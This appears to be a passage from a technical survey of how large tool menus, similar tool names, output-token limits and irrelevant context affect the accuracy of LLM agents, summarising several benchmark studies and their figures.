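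With 126 distractors at a distance of 10, the agent is right 99.4 per cent of the time. Adding one similar tool, at a distance of 1, lowers that to 72.8 per cent. That one tool does far more harm than the 126 distinct ones, so the number of tools is a poor guide to how hard the choice is. *Looking Is Not Picking* found the same pattern in real models, some of which made almost no mistakes among distinct tools but began to fail when the distractors were near-synonyms of the right one.

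Choosing the twin does no harm if it does the job equally well. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) therefore defines *distraction* as any change in which tool the agent selects after additions, and judges separately whether the selected tool is satisfactory. The second model also overestimates the danger when the agent misjudges similar tools in the same way. An agent that overrates all its mailbox tools by the same amount will still rank them correctly against each other.

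The models also leave out an agent's ability to check and correct its choices. In the worst case of the first model, with d = 5 and 127 distractors, the agent made four correct choices in a row only 8 per cent of the time. If it notices 90 per cent of its wrong choices and can then choose once more, its success rate on each choice rises from 53.9 to 76.3 per cent, and its chance of getting all four right rises to 34 per cent. With 7 distractors, the same second chance raises the chance of getting all four right from 83 to 97 per cent.

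This calculation assumes that the second choice is independent of the first, which favors the agent, because whatever made the wrong tool look right is still in the prompt. The agent is also more likely to notice its mistake if the tool returns an error message than if it returns a plausible record from the wrong region. Even an agent that notices may not act on it, like those that kept querying a source they had judged useless.

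## Tool-selection errors when the menu is large

The choice models allow for one kind of mistake, picking the wrong option from a list. A real tool call involves several decisions. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 pm. The agent needs two calls. It must first use a tool named `search_events` to find the appointment's identifier, then pass that identifier and the new time to `update_event`. It can go wrong in at least six ways:

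1. *Calling a tool unnecessarily.* The user asks how long it is until the appointment, the time is already in the conversation, and the agent searches the calendar anyway.
2. *Overlooking a useful tool.* The agent replies that it has no access to the calendar.
3. *Choosing a near-duplicate or a related tool.* The agent uses `create_event` instead of `update_event`, and the user ends up with two appointments.
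4. *Calling a tool before its inputs exist.* The agent calls `update_event` without having looked up the identifier.
5. *Inventing a tool name.* The agent calls `reschedule_event`, which isn't on the menu.
6. *Filling in wrong parameters.* The agent calls the right tool and enters 4 am.

*TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) labels failed runs with a similar list, and it separates parameters that break the schema's format from correctly formatted parameters with the wrong value. The difference matters because a scaffold can automatically reject a malformed parameter or an invented name and show the agent an error message, but it can't detect a well-formed call to the wrong tool.

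Mistaken calls that run without an error message seem to be the larger problem on long menus. With 100 tools in view, the agents that Babu and Iyer tested made an average of 1.25 wrong calls per task. They made only 0.03 premature calls, although that count covers only tools that write, send, update, share or delete something. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on investigations of natural disasters. When its menu grew from 6 tools to 170, the share of calls that ran without an error rose from 92.5 to 95.0 per cent, but the agent's score fell by 9.8 points.

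Models differ greatly in how readily they make unnecessary calls. In one test on mathematics problems, Choi and colleagues removed every tool the problem required and left five others from the same field. Claude 4.6 called tools on 15 per cent of the questions, down from 68 per cent when the required tools were also available, and its accuracy stayed at 97.8 per cent. Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, called tools slightly more often than before, on 93 per cent of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 14.6 to 8.1 per cent.

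### Seeing the right tool and choosing another

*Looking Is Not Picking* tests whether these errors occur because the right tool gets lost in a long prompt, by measuring the model's attention to each tool's description. Three open models worked through 900 problems in total from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard collection of tool-use questions, and chose the wrong tool 198 times. In 80 per cent of those failures, the right tool's description received more attention than any other tool's, compared with 21 per cent expected by chance. The right tool was neglected in only 10 per cent of the failures.

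The paper then compares ways of correcting the same 198 failures. Some change the prompt, and others change the model's internal computation or its output.

| Intervention | Failures corrected | Correct choices broken |
|---|---|---|
| Move the right tool to the top of the list | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| Repeat the right tool's description | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| Make the right tool's name more likely in the output | 59.1% | 0.0% |
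| Increase attention to the right tool's entry | 90.9% | 2.7% |

All of these interventions require knowing the right answer in advance, so they can be used to locate the fault but not to fix it. *Looking Is Not Picking* concludes that the fault lies in the late stage where the model turns what it has read into a choice. If so, the failures violate the assumption of correct selection, and rearranging the menu won't do much to prevent them.

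Part of the effect may come from the model copying the tool's name, which is included in the entry that received extra attention. When the intervention covered only the description, it corrected 43.9 per cent of the failures but made 38.7 per cent of the correct choices wrong, and overall accuracy fell from 78 to 57 per cent.

In a separate test, attention measured while the model wrote its answer predicted success moderately well, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Attention measured just before the answer scored only 0.60. Some of the attention to a tool may therefore result from the choice rather than cause it.

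The chance rate of 21 per cent also implies that a typical question had only about five tools. These models chose wrongly on short menus even though they gave the right tool the most attention. On a menu of 128 tools, the right one might no longer get the most attention.

### Shorter menus can be harder

Babu and Iyer's main experiment compares a full menu of 100 tools with several shorter ones. They wrote 102 calendar, email and file tasks, each with one intended sequence of calls, and the tools returned fixed, simulated replies. The full menu included near-duplicates such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`, tools that would be useful only later in the task, and tools from unrelated fields such as payments. At each step, the model received the user's request, a list of the information the agent already had, and the tools selected by the method being tested.

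With all 100 tools available, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite completed every task, while Nova 2 Pro Preview completed 83 per cent and Claude 3.5 Haiku 48 per cent. Nova 2 Lite made an average of 1.10 wrong calls per task, which shows that many wrong calls did not cause a task to fail. When Babu and Iyer used a planning program to work out the next step and show the model only the tool for that step, Claude 3.5 Haiku's success rate rose to 94 per cent.

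That is a large gain for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a menu with one tool leaves almost nothing to choose. The planning program had already selected the tool, using a record of what each tool requires and produces. The comparison therefore measures how much a model loses by having to choose at all, not the effect of going from 8 tools to 100.

The intermediate menus gave a less tidy result:

| What the model saw | Tools per step | Tasks completed |
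|---|---|---|
| The full menu | 100 | 83% |
| The 10 best keyword matches | 10 | 72% |
| The 5 best keyword matches | 5 | 61% |
| Every tool whose inputs were available | 5.7 | 65% |
| The tool for the next step | 1 | 99% |

The keyword lists did worse than the full menu, perhaps because they sometimes left out a tool the agent needed. The result for the list of tools whose inputs were available is harder to explain. That list should always have included the right next tool, since its inputs would be available, yet the models' completion rate was 18 points lower than with the full menu. The full menu may have helped the models plan. An agent that can see `update_event` has a reason to look for an event's identifier, even though it can't call `update_event` yet. If this explanation is right, removing a tool can make an agent do worse even when the agent can't call that tool yet.

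Repantis and colleagues report a similar trade-off. When the right tool was on the list, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose more accurately from shorter lists than from lists of five. But the shorter lists, which averaged 2.2 tools, included the right tool for only 77 per cent of the queries, compared with 84 per cent for the lists of five. Over all 120 queries, Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 73.3 per cent of the time from five tools and 71.7 per cent from the shorter lists. That is a difference of about two queries, so neither length was clearly better.

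On the 23 queries where the search system had ranked the right tool between second and fifth, Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 60.9 per cent of the time from five tools and about 48 per cent of the time from the shorter lists. The shorter lists included the right tool for only 62 per cent of these queries. When they did, Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 76.8 per cent of the time, which makes the gap look larger, but those queries may have been easier.

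Some of the choices recorded as errors may have been valid. Repantis and colleagues built their catalog by pooling 370 functions from separate test questions, and it contains `calc_area_triangle`, `calculate_triangle_area` and `calculate_area`. They count only one function as correct for each query, so a model that picks a different function gets no credit, even if that function would have returned the right area.

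### How much similarity matters

Choi and colleagues ran the most systematic test of tool similarity. They turned the steps of published solutions to competition mathematics problems into small tools, such as a function that lists the common divisors of two numbers. The model receives each tool's name, description and parameters but not its code. After checks and repairs, the benchmark had 7,699 questions and 12,369 tools.

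For each question, Choi and colleagues put the required tools on the menu and added 5, 10, 20 or 50 distractors, taken from other questions. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so a difference between 5 and 50 can't come from a lucky draw of easier distractors. They chose the distractors at five levels of similarity:

1. random tools from other fields of mathematics
2. random tools from the whole collection
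3. random tools from the same field
4. the tools whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the required ones
5. the tools that share the most mathematical keywords with the required ones, with closeness in meaning as a tie-breaker

If similarity were the main problem, the damage should increase from level 1 to level 5. Choi and colleagues measured the share of questions that a model had answered correctly with only the required tools and still answered correctly after they added distractors.

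| Model | Other fields (level 1) | Same field (level 3) | Most shared keywords (level 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 89.4% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 90.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3-8B | 66.1% | 66.8% | 73.0% |

Only Qwen2.5-7B behaved as expected. GPT-4o-mini's share stayed about the same at every level, and Llama 3-8B did better with the similar distractors than with the unrelated ones. These shares also overstate the harm, because they include answers that went from right to wrong but not those that went from wrong to right. With five distractors from the same field, Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy rose slightly, from 59.6 to 60.6 per cent.

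The number of distractors mattered even less. On problems with four dependent steps, GPT-4o-mini answered 78 per cent correctly with five of the most similar distractors and 85 per cent with fifty. On five-step problems, it answered 65 and 68 per cent correctly. Problem length had a much larger effect. With only the required tools on the menu, its accuracy fell from 88 per cent on two-step problems to 60 per cent on six-step ones.

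Choi and colleagues conclude that similar distractors do the most damage on problems with many steps. The evidence is thin for problems with eight or more steps. There were probably only about seven of them, since their scores are all multiples of one seventh, so a single answer would move the score by 14 points.

The stronger models were barely affected. With five distractors from the same field, Claude 4.6 fell from 98.4 to 97.8 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 99.2 to 99.0, and GPT-5 stayed at 99.2. GPT-5's result is weak evidence about its ability to choose tools, because it called one on only about 4 or 5 per cent of the questions and solved the rest without them. Claude 4.6's result is more informative, since it called tools on about two thirds of the questions and lost only 0.6 points.

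Similar tools did little harm here, although a single close twin was very damaging in the choice model and near-synonyms caused real models to make errors in *Looking Is Not Picking*. Part of the reason may be that similar mathematical tools can often substitute for each other. A function that solves one type of equation may also solve another, with suitable parameters. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the extra tools could never substitute for the right ones. Similar wording is likely to hurt most when the tools do different things.

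### A catalog of 170 scientific tools

Cui and colleagues tested tool menus on harder tasks. In each one, the agent gets a question about a documented disaster, such as the 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, and typically 34 files. It has to decide which records to use, do the calculations and explain the result. The main score, out of 100, averages a mark for the answer and a mark for the investigation behind it.

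Six general tools, including file search, data inspection and a tool for running Python code, are enough to carry out every task. Cui and colleagues added up to 164 specialised ones, for instance for climate data or fire damage, with each menu containing the smaller ones. The additions offered shortcuts but were not essential to any task. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with each menu:

| Tools on the menu | Score | Files inspected per task | Python runs per task |
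|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65.0 | 12.8 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 58.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 60.0 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 59.8 | 12.0 | 4.1 |
| 70 | 60.0 | 11.4 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 63.5 | 12.0 | 3.6 |
| 170 | 55.2 | 9.6 | 2.6 |

The score with the full catalog was 9.8 points lower than with the six-tool menu, and token use was 19 per cent higher. But adding the first four tools had already lowered the score by 6.3 points, and with 100 tools it was almost back to the six-tool level. If the number of tools were the whole explanation, the score should have fallen steadily as tools were added.

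Cui and colleagues suggest that the specialised tools offer several similar ways to analyse the same data, each with its own assumptions about units, time windows and averaging. An agent may then combine results that aren't comparable. With the full catalog, GPT-5.5 also seems to have partly replaced its own reading and calculation with specialised tools, which ran without errors but didn't lead to better answers. It inspected a quarter fewer files and ran Python code less than half as often, as the last two columns show.

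The uneven pattern may also be noise. The averages per task are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests that Cui and colleagues used only about 20 tasks for this comparison. They give no margin of error for the series, but give one for other changes tested on the same tasks. Replacing the tools' names with meaningless ones, for example, lowered the score by 8.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 23.6 points to a gain of 6.3. A fall of 9.8 points could have a similar margin.

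A single bad run may explain much of the fall. On tasks labelled as combining many sources, the score dropped from 97.5 with 6 tools to 47.5 with 170. If there were only two such tasks, one of them going from full marks to zero would produce exactly this drop. Over 20 tasks, that one failure would account for about 5 points of the 9.8-point fall.

Choosing tools was probably not the agent's main difficulty. Cui and colleagues gave the agent a menu of 20 tools that a search system had selected for the task, then tested different kinds of extra help. Telling the agent which types of tool were useful raised its score by 2.2 points, well within the margin of error. Telling it which files were relevant raised its score by 14.7 points, with an interval from 5.5 to 24.7.

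### Older and larger estimates

The best-known figures for large menus are much worse than any of these. Gan and Sun (2025) reported in *RAG-MCP* that a model selected the right tool about 14 per cent of the time when its prompt described every tool, and 43 per cent of the time when a search system first narrowed the list. According to Repantis and colleagues, the same paper shows a clear decline in accuracy as the number of candidate tools grows from 1 to 11,100.

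The two percentages come from one model, a January 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen-max, and one kind of task, web search, though people often quote them as a general measure of the harm from long menus. Even with the short list, the model chose wrongly more than half the time, so it had serious trouble with this test whatever the length of the menu. The 29-point gap is a fair estimate of how much a search system helped that model in the spring of 2025, but it gives little idea of how much a newer agent loses from a long menu, particularly one with 100 tools rather than thousands.

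Kate and colleagues (2025), in *LongFuncEval*, tested several models with long context windows and found that performance dropped by between 7 and 85 per cent as they increased the number of tools. These models are also old by now, but the results still show how much models of the same generation differed on the same kind of test, with the largest drop about twelve times the smallest.

### When extra tools help

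Other studies found gains from tools that the task didn't strictly need. In *InData*, a benchmark for data analysis, large models did better with all 100 tools than with only a set sufficient to solve the problem, while small models did worse. The extra tools may offer shorter solutions, or ones that suit a particular model better, but the model has to be able to recognise them.

When Choi and colleagues removed the required tools from the menu and left only distractors from other fields, models did better with larger menus. On three-step problems, Llama 3-8B answered 14 per cent correctly with 5 distractors and 38 per cent with 50, while GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 67 to 77 per cent. With more tools to choose from, the models were more likely to find a substitute for a missing one.

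In one run, Qwen2.5-7B had to calculate 2a + 3b for two complex numbers without the required tools for complex arithmetic. It wrote each number as a pair of coordinates and got the right answer using a tool for adding vectors, which Choi and colleagues had included as a distractor from a different problem.

*InfoMosaic-Bench* (2025) tests how well agents find information from many kinds of sources. Specialised tools improved the agents' scores in some domains and lowered them in others. An average over the domains would hide the losses, so an operator who works in only one domain needs the result for that domain. Incorrect tool selection or use accounted for only 22.4 per cent of the failures.

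These gains don't contradict the losses elsewhere, because some of the extra tools could be useful, unlike those in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

### Tools from different suppliers

In all these experiments, researchers chose the tools and usually made sure that each had a distinct name. Choi and colleagues added endings to identical names, producing names such as `solve_linear_a` and `solve_linear_b`. In practice, an agent's menu often combines tools from several suppliers who never coordinated with each other. Agents usually connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which programs called servers offer tools to agents.

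*Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (Microsoft Research, 2025) surveyed 1,470 MCP servers and found 775 tools that shared a name with a tool on another server. The most common name, "search", appeared on 32 servers. The largest server offered 256 tools, so a user who connects a few large servers could easily exceed the 100 or 170 tools used in the experiments.

Microsoft uses the term *tool-space interference* for a loss of performance that occurs when individually reasonable tools or agents are available together. Suppose an agent can save changes to a program's code by typing a command, calling a special tool or operating a website. Each method works, but an agent that switches between them may lose track of which changes it has saved. Because no single tool causes the problem, a supplier that tests its own server in isolation wouldn't find it.

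The survey examined how suppliers design their tools, and it is good evidence that clashing names and very long menus are common. It doesn't establish how much harm they do, because it didn't measure how often agents fail as a result. The controlled studies can't establish this either, because most of them prevent name clashes by design.

### What predicts the harm

The number of tools is a poor predictor of an agent's performance, at least up to about 170 tools. GPT-4o-mini did no worse with 50 distractors than with 5, GPT-5.5 did better with 100 tools than with 10, and the models in Babu and Iyer's study completed more tasks with 100 tools than with the five or six that were ready to run. The number may matter more in the thousands, but the only evidence here for menus that large comes from an older model. A long menu also takes up space in the context window, which can make the agent do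 worse even if it always chooses the right tool.

Similarity between tools predicts harm better, but only when a tool's description makes it look right for the task and its effect is wrong. For example, an agent might create a second appointment instead of moving the first. Similarity measures based on wording can't distinguish such tools from useful substitutes. This may explain why, of the three models that Choi and colleagues tested at all five levels, these measures predicted the losses of only one.

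The model is the strongest predictor of performance with a large menu. Given the same 100 tools and tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had very different results, with one completing every task and the other fewer than half. Models in the experiment by Xu and colleagues also differed widely on identical menus, although the limit on output contributed to the differences.

A model's strength depends on the task, though. Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record comes from short office tasks with one intended sequence of calls. The newer and stronger GPT-5.5 scored only 65 out of 100 on the disaster investigations with six tools, which left it far more room to do worse with 170. If its 9.8-point loss is real, a model that handles a long menu perfectly on easy work may still do worse with one on hard work. Operators therefore need to test the long menu on tasks as difficult as those the agent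 will do.

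## What unused tools and text cost in context and output limits

Besides inviting wrong choices, the schemas of unused tools can lower an agent's score in three ways:

- *Lost space.* The schemas take up room in the context window and count towards any limit on total tokens, which leaves less for records and further steps.
- *Distraction.* The schemas change how the model deals with the rest of the prompt, even when there is plenty of room.
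- *Truncation.* The model reasons for longer about a longer menu and hits its output limit before it has called a tool or given an answer.

Lost space violates the assumption of free presence, and distraction violates the assumption of inert presence. Truncation involves both, because the menu changes the model's behaviour and that change is harmful only because output is limited.

### How runs with long menus end

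The experiment by Xu and colleagues can separate truncation from other causes, because they recorded which limit, if any, ended each failed run. Every configuration worked under the same budgets:

- 1,024 tokens for each response, including any reasoning that the provider counts as output
- 128,000 tokens for the whole run, counting the prompt again each time the model reads it
- two tool calls more than the task's minimum

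A response that reached 1,024 tokens ended the run in failure. That limit is tight for a model that reasons at length, but it is enough for the tasks. In successful runs, half of the responses had at most 152 tokens, and 99 per cent had at most 476.

When the number of available tools rose from 8 to 128, the share of truncated runs rose from 1.6 to 13.6 per cent. Of the 411 truncated runs with 128 tools, 391 ended before the model called any tool. Reasoning counts were available for nine configurations. Of their 171 truncated first responses with 128 tools, 120 were entirely reasoning, and most of those came from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

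Xu and colleagues then compared 3,024 pairs of runs in which the same model did the same task with 8 tools and with 128. Going from 8 tools to 128 turned 472 successes into failures and 101 failures into successes, so the success rate fell by 12.3 points on average. In 343 of the 472 new failures, the run with 128 tools hit the output limit. Among the 2,595 pairs in which neither run hit the limit, the success rate fell by only 1.5 points. That figure may slightly understate the drop, because the tasks in those pairs may be easier.

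Truncation also predicted which models lost the most, with a correlation of −0.95 across the 21 configurations. For the eight configurations that never hit the limit, the effect of the longer menu ranged from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 2.8.

Statistics on wrong tool choices can hide this kind of failure. The benchmark's grader checks a run's obligations in order and labels a failed run by the first one it missed. It labelled 849 failures as tool-selection errors, but the model made no tool call in any of them, and 838 of them had hit the output limit.

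### Raising the output limit

The correlation doesn't prove that the limit caused the losses, because every truncated run fails by rule. Xu and colleagues therefore ran eight configurations again, with limits of 1,024 and 16,384 tokens side by side. Six of the eight had been hitting the limit often:

| Configuration | Effect of the longer menu, 1,024 tokens | Effect of the longer menu, 16,384 tokens |
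|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −62.8 | −2.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | −61.8 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | −46.5 | −4.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −35.1 | −3.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −29.5 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | −26.4 | −4.2 |
| All six | −43.7 | −2.7 |

With the higher limit, these models hit it in at most 1.4 per cent of their runs with 128 tools, compared with 31 to 70 per cent before. The estimated loss is now 2.7 points (95 per cent interval 0.9 to 4.7), so a small loss probably remains. The two other configurations, which rarely or never hit the limit, changed by less than 3 points.

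The higher limit probably didn't raise the ceiling, since 1,024 tokens were already enough for a policy that calls the right tool without much deliberation. It reduced the shortfall by giving these models room for the long reasoning they tend to do before acting. A model trained to reason less about irrelevant tools could have avoided the same loss under the old limit.

In an earlier test, Xu and colleagues tried a smaller increase, raising the output limit fourfold for two of the models that hit it often. Both still hit it in 20 to 25 per cent of their runs with 128 tools, and their average loss shrank only from 23.6 points to 21.3. An operator might have wrongly concluded from this that the limit wasn't the problem. Xu and colleagues treat a result as a measure of the menu's effect without the limit only if truncation falls below 5 per cent.

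### Losses without truncation

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points, although it hit the output limit in only 0.7 per cent of its runs with 128 tools. Xu and colleagues requested high reasoning effort only for this configuration, but it wasn't among the eight they tested with the higher limit, so the cause of the loss is still unknown.

The average loss rises from 12.3 points to 17.5 when the extra tools stay visible after the first working call. An ordinary scaffold couldn't remove them at that point, because it doesn't know which tools the task requires. Some of the models that had never hit the output limit did much worse with the full menu visible throughout. GPT-5.6 Luna went from a gain of 2.8 points to a loss of 16.7, and GPT-5.6 Terra from a loss of 2.1 to a loss of 11.1. The two versions of the menu are identical until the first working call, so most of the extra loss must have come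 later in the run. Xu and colleagues tested the higher output limit only with the shrinking menu, so their 2.7-point figure doesn't apply to an agent that sees all 128 tools throughout.

Even one unneeded tool can change how a model behaves. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) repeated 2,945 trials in which models had answered correctly, this time giving them a tool they didn't need. In 1,056 of the trials, or 36 per cent, the answer became wrong, often without any call to the tool. The model Flash-Lite, for instance, correctly identified an anemometer without the tool, but with it replied that it could only provide weather information. A single schema takes up little space, so this looks like a clear failure of inert presence. The model seems to have treated the tool as a sign of what it was allowed to talk about. The 36 per cent overstates the net harm, because it leaves out answers that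 went from wrong to right, and some answers would have changed on a second attempt even without the tool.

### When the run's token budget gives out

Unused schemas also use part of the run's total token budget, because the model processes them again at every step. With the full menu visible, the average prompt text per run rose from 15,714 tokens with 8 tools to 37,659 with 128, an increase equal to 17 per cent of the 128,000-token budget. The increase would be larger for runs that last to the end, since the average includes runs that stopped after one truncated response.

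Xu and colleagues show what happens when this budget runs out, using longer tasks rather than longer lists of tools. They placed the same facts behind chains of records, each pointing to the next, so that the shortest solution took 2, 6, 14 or 30 calls. The success rate was 91.2 per cent with 2 calls, 87.5 with 6, 85.0 with 14, and zero with 30. On the 30-call tasks, 69 of the 80 runs exceeded the token budget, and none got past 23 calls. In a larger version of the test, a simple program followed the chain and made nearly all the calls in place of the model. The success rate on the 30-call tasks rose from zero to 96.6 per cent, and average token use per run fell from 130,000 to about 21,000.

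Under the plain agent cycle, then, even a perfect policy would probably have failed the 30-call tasks, because rereading the growing prompt at each step uses more tokens than the budget allows. The best achievable performance therefore fell. A long tool menu could also push a task over the budget when it would otherwise just fit. If unused schemas added 4,000 tokens to every step, they would use 80,000 tokens over 20 steps.

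### A larger catalog the model never sees

Many systems keep most of their tools out of the prompt and use a search program to pick a shortlist. Xu and colleagues tested this with catalogs of 32, 512 and 2,048 tools, always giving the model a list of 16. With the largest catalog, a plain keyword search put all the required tools on the list 19.4 per cent of the time, compared with 77.8 per cent for a search that first chose the right service and then ranked its tools. As the catalog grew from 32 to 2,048 tools, the success rate fell by 79.6 percentage points with the keyword search and by 21.6 points with the service-first search.

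Performance dropped because required tools were left off the shortlist when the catalog grew, so the model couldn't call them. The model's menu had 16 tools in every case, which rules out distraction and lost space as explanations. This failure of inclusion lowers the best performance any model can reach, so switching to a better model or allowing more tokens wouldn't help.

### How far the benchmark's results carry

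The losses were much smaller on ToolSandbox, an existing benchmark in which agents use tools in conversation. Xu and colleagues ran 12 configurations on 32 of its scenarios. Adding ten distractors changed the success rate by −0.5 points, and showing every available tool changed it by −2.9 points, with an interval from −7.0 to +0.5. Neither change is clearly different from zero. Token use rose much more clearly, by about 5,300 tokens per run with the ten distractors and 16,900 with every tool.

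The main experiment used synthetic records and one fixed set of budgets. Xu and colleagues varied the output limit but never the token budget for the run or the limit on calls. The same output limit doesn't test every model in quite the same way, because providers differ in what they count as output. Xu and colleagues also ran most combinations of model, task and menu only once. In a subset they ran three times, the outcomes disagreed in 12 per cent of cases. The averages over many models are therefore more reliable than the figure for any one model.

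### Irrelevant text and sheer length

Surplus text can do harm in the same ways as surplus tools, and researchers have studied it for longer. *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to two earlier findings. Shi and colleagues (2023) reported that irrelevant information in a prompt made the best models of the time do worse on various tasks. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that models used information less well when it was in the middle of a long prompt. Repantis and colleagues also ran a small test, with 50 questions per setting, and found that a model's accuracy could fall substantially when a search system supplied 100 documents instead of 10.

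In all these cases, the model might have failed to find the relevant passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule this out. They split short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming into facts and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the two. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly at the full length, yet its accuracy in answering them was 24.2 per cent lower than with the short prompt.

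Du and colleagues then made the filler less and less distracting. When they replaced the essays with blank space, Llama and a second small model, Mistral-7B, still lost at least 7 points on every task. Finally, they blocked the models from attending to the filler, so that it only increased the distance between the facts and the question. Llama's score on the programming problems fell from 57.3 per cent to 7.3 per cent. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone does harm.

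The blocked-filler result is the most striking part of the evidence but also the least convincing. If blocking only removed distraction, it should have hurt less than visible blank space, but Llama's score on the programming problems fell 50 points with blocked filler and only 19.4 with blank space. Blocking may put the model in a situation that never occurred in its training. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) repeated the blocked-filler test and argues that the result doesn't hold up when compared with a control that leaves the filler visible. It attributes most of the loss that grows with length to text that competes with the right answer.

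The larger models Du and colleagues tested also lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o's score didn't change on sums of variables and fell by 1.0 point on general knowledge, 3.1 on programming and 7.0 on arithmetic. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on arithmetic. Claude's figures are hard to use because the rows for two tasks are identical, which suggests a copying error.

Newer studies mostly find that prompt length alone does little harm. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested models on prompts containing many items to process. Padding the items with noise more than doubled the prompt's length but left success rates about the same. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested models on real-world graphs with prompts of 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38 and 44 per cent throughout, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71 to 60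 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant, but if an 11-point fall isn't significant, the test could easily miss a smaller one.

Misleading text seems to do more harm, even in small amounts. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the share of hard distractors in a long prompt. These are passages that are easy to confuse with the right one. The first 10 per cent caused a steep fall in performance, and adding more made little difference. An operator who filters out half of the misleading documents may therefore see hardly any improvement.

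### Old tool results

An agent also produces surplus text of its own, because every tool result stays in the prompt under the plain cycle. Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Context, Better Agents*, studied an agent that enters hotel bills into Microsoft's accounting software. It must split each bill into items until exactly $0.00 remains, and each tool call returns a detailed snapshot of the current form. They ran GPT-5 on 50 bills, five times each, with three ways of handling the history:

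| What stays in the prompt | Bills completed | Failures from outdated forms | Failures from stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 71.0% | 34 | 9 |
| The last five tool calls | 79.0% | 6 | 18 |
| The last five and a short summary | 91.6% | 4 | 3 |

With the full history, the agent often acted on an old snapshot as if it were current. Deleting the old snapshots prevented most of these errors, but the agent then lost track of how much of the bill it had entered and stopped too soon twice as often. Adding a summary of the deleted steps solved this problem, and the agent used 63 per cent fewer tokens than with the full history.

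Keeping only the last five calls deletes part of the full history, so the shorter history is a garbling of the full one in Blackwell's sense. If the full history fits in the context window, its ceiling is at least as high, so the 8 points GPT-5 gained with the shorter history are a reduction in shortfall. That estimate is uncertain because the intervals for the first two rows overlap slightly. The 20.6-point gain from deleting and summarising is more certain, but it isn't due to shorter text alone, because writing the summaries took extra model calls.

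*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that shortening the history had the opposite effect. Agents did worse as tasks grew from 2 dependent steps to 32, and compressing the history made the decline steeper. Padding the history with extra text lowered success but didn't make the decline steeper, so the number of steps seems to matter more than the amount of text. The two studies probably differ in whether the agent still needed the old text. A form's latest snapshot replaces the earlier ones, but in many other tasks a later step needs the exact result of an earlier one. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) warns that cutting text can remove distractors and needed information at the same time, and that tests of shorter prompts often don't separate the two effects.

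The most direct way to use less text is to have the model discard what it doesn't need. Du and colleagues asked a model to copy out the relevant facts, then gave it a new prompt with only those facts and the question. On arithmetic problems accompanied by about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. It also raised accuracy from 70.6 to 76.2 per cent when there were no essays to remove, so some of the gain came from restating the problem. The method resembles the counterpart policy in the dominance proof, but deleting the additions requires an extra pass and works only if the model can find the right facts.

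### What remains when there is room to spare

A larger context window helps only if the old one was full. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on 15 kinds of office task, such as collecting exam dates from course pages and emails. The instructions stayed the same while the information in the agent's environment grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Context window | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
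|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

At 128,000 tokens, the average run came to about 141,000 tokens for GPT-5.2 and 101,000 for Gemini 3 Flash. That is far below what either model can hold, but both had lost a large part of their original success rate. Some errors occurred after the model had found the right information. One model correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later wrote 2.46. Other errors came from giving up too soon. One agent, asked to find all products that met certain criteria, looked at the first 100 in a shop with more than 200, found none and stopped. Beyond about 96,000 tokens, most models made no more tool calls than before, although there was more to look through.

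Some of these losses come from longer tasks rather than irrelevant text, because a larger shop also has more products that the agent needs to check. Zeng and colleagues don't measure the two effects separately. Their results show that an agent can do worse even with room left in its context window, but not how much of the loss is due to irrelevant text.

At 128,000 tokens, deleting half of the accumulated tool results whenever the prompt grew too long made little difference. GPT-5.2 succeeded in one more run out of 75, and Gemini 3 Flash in two more. Letting the models handle tool results in code, so that the raw text never entered the prompt, helped more, adding eight successful runs for GPT-5.2 and seven for Gemini 3 Flash.

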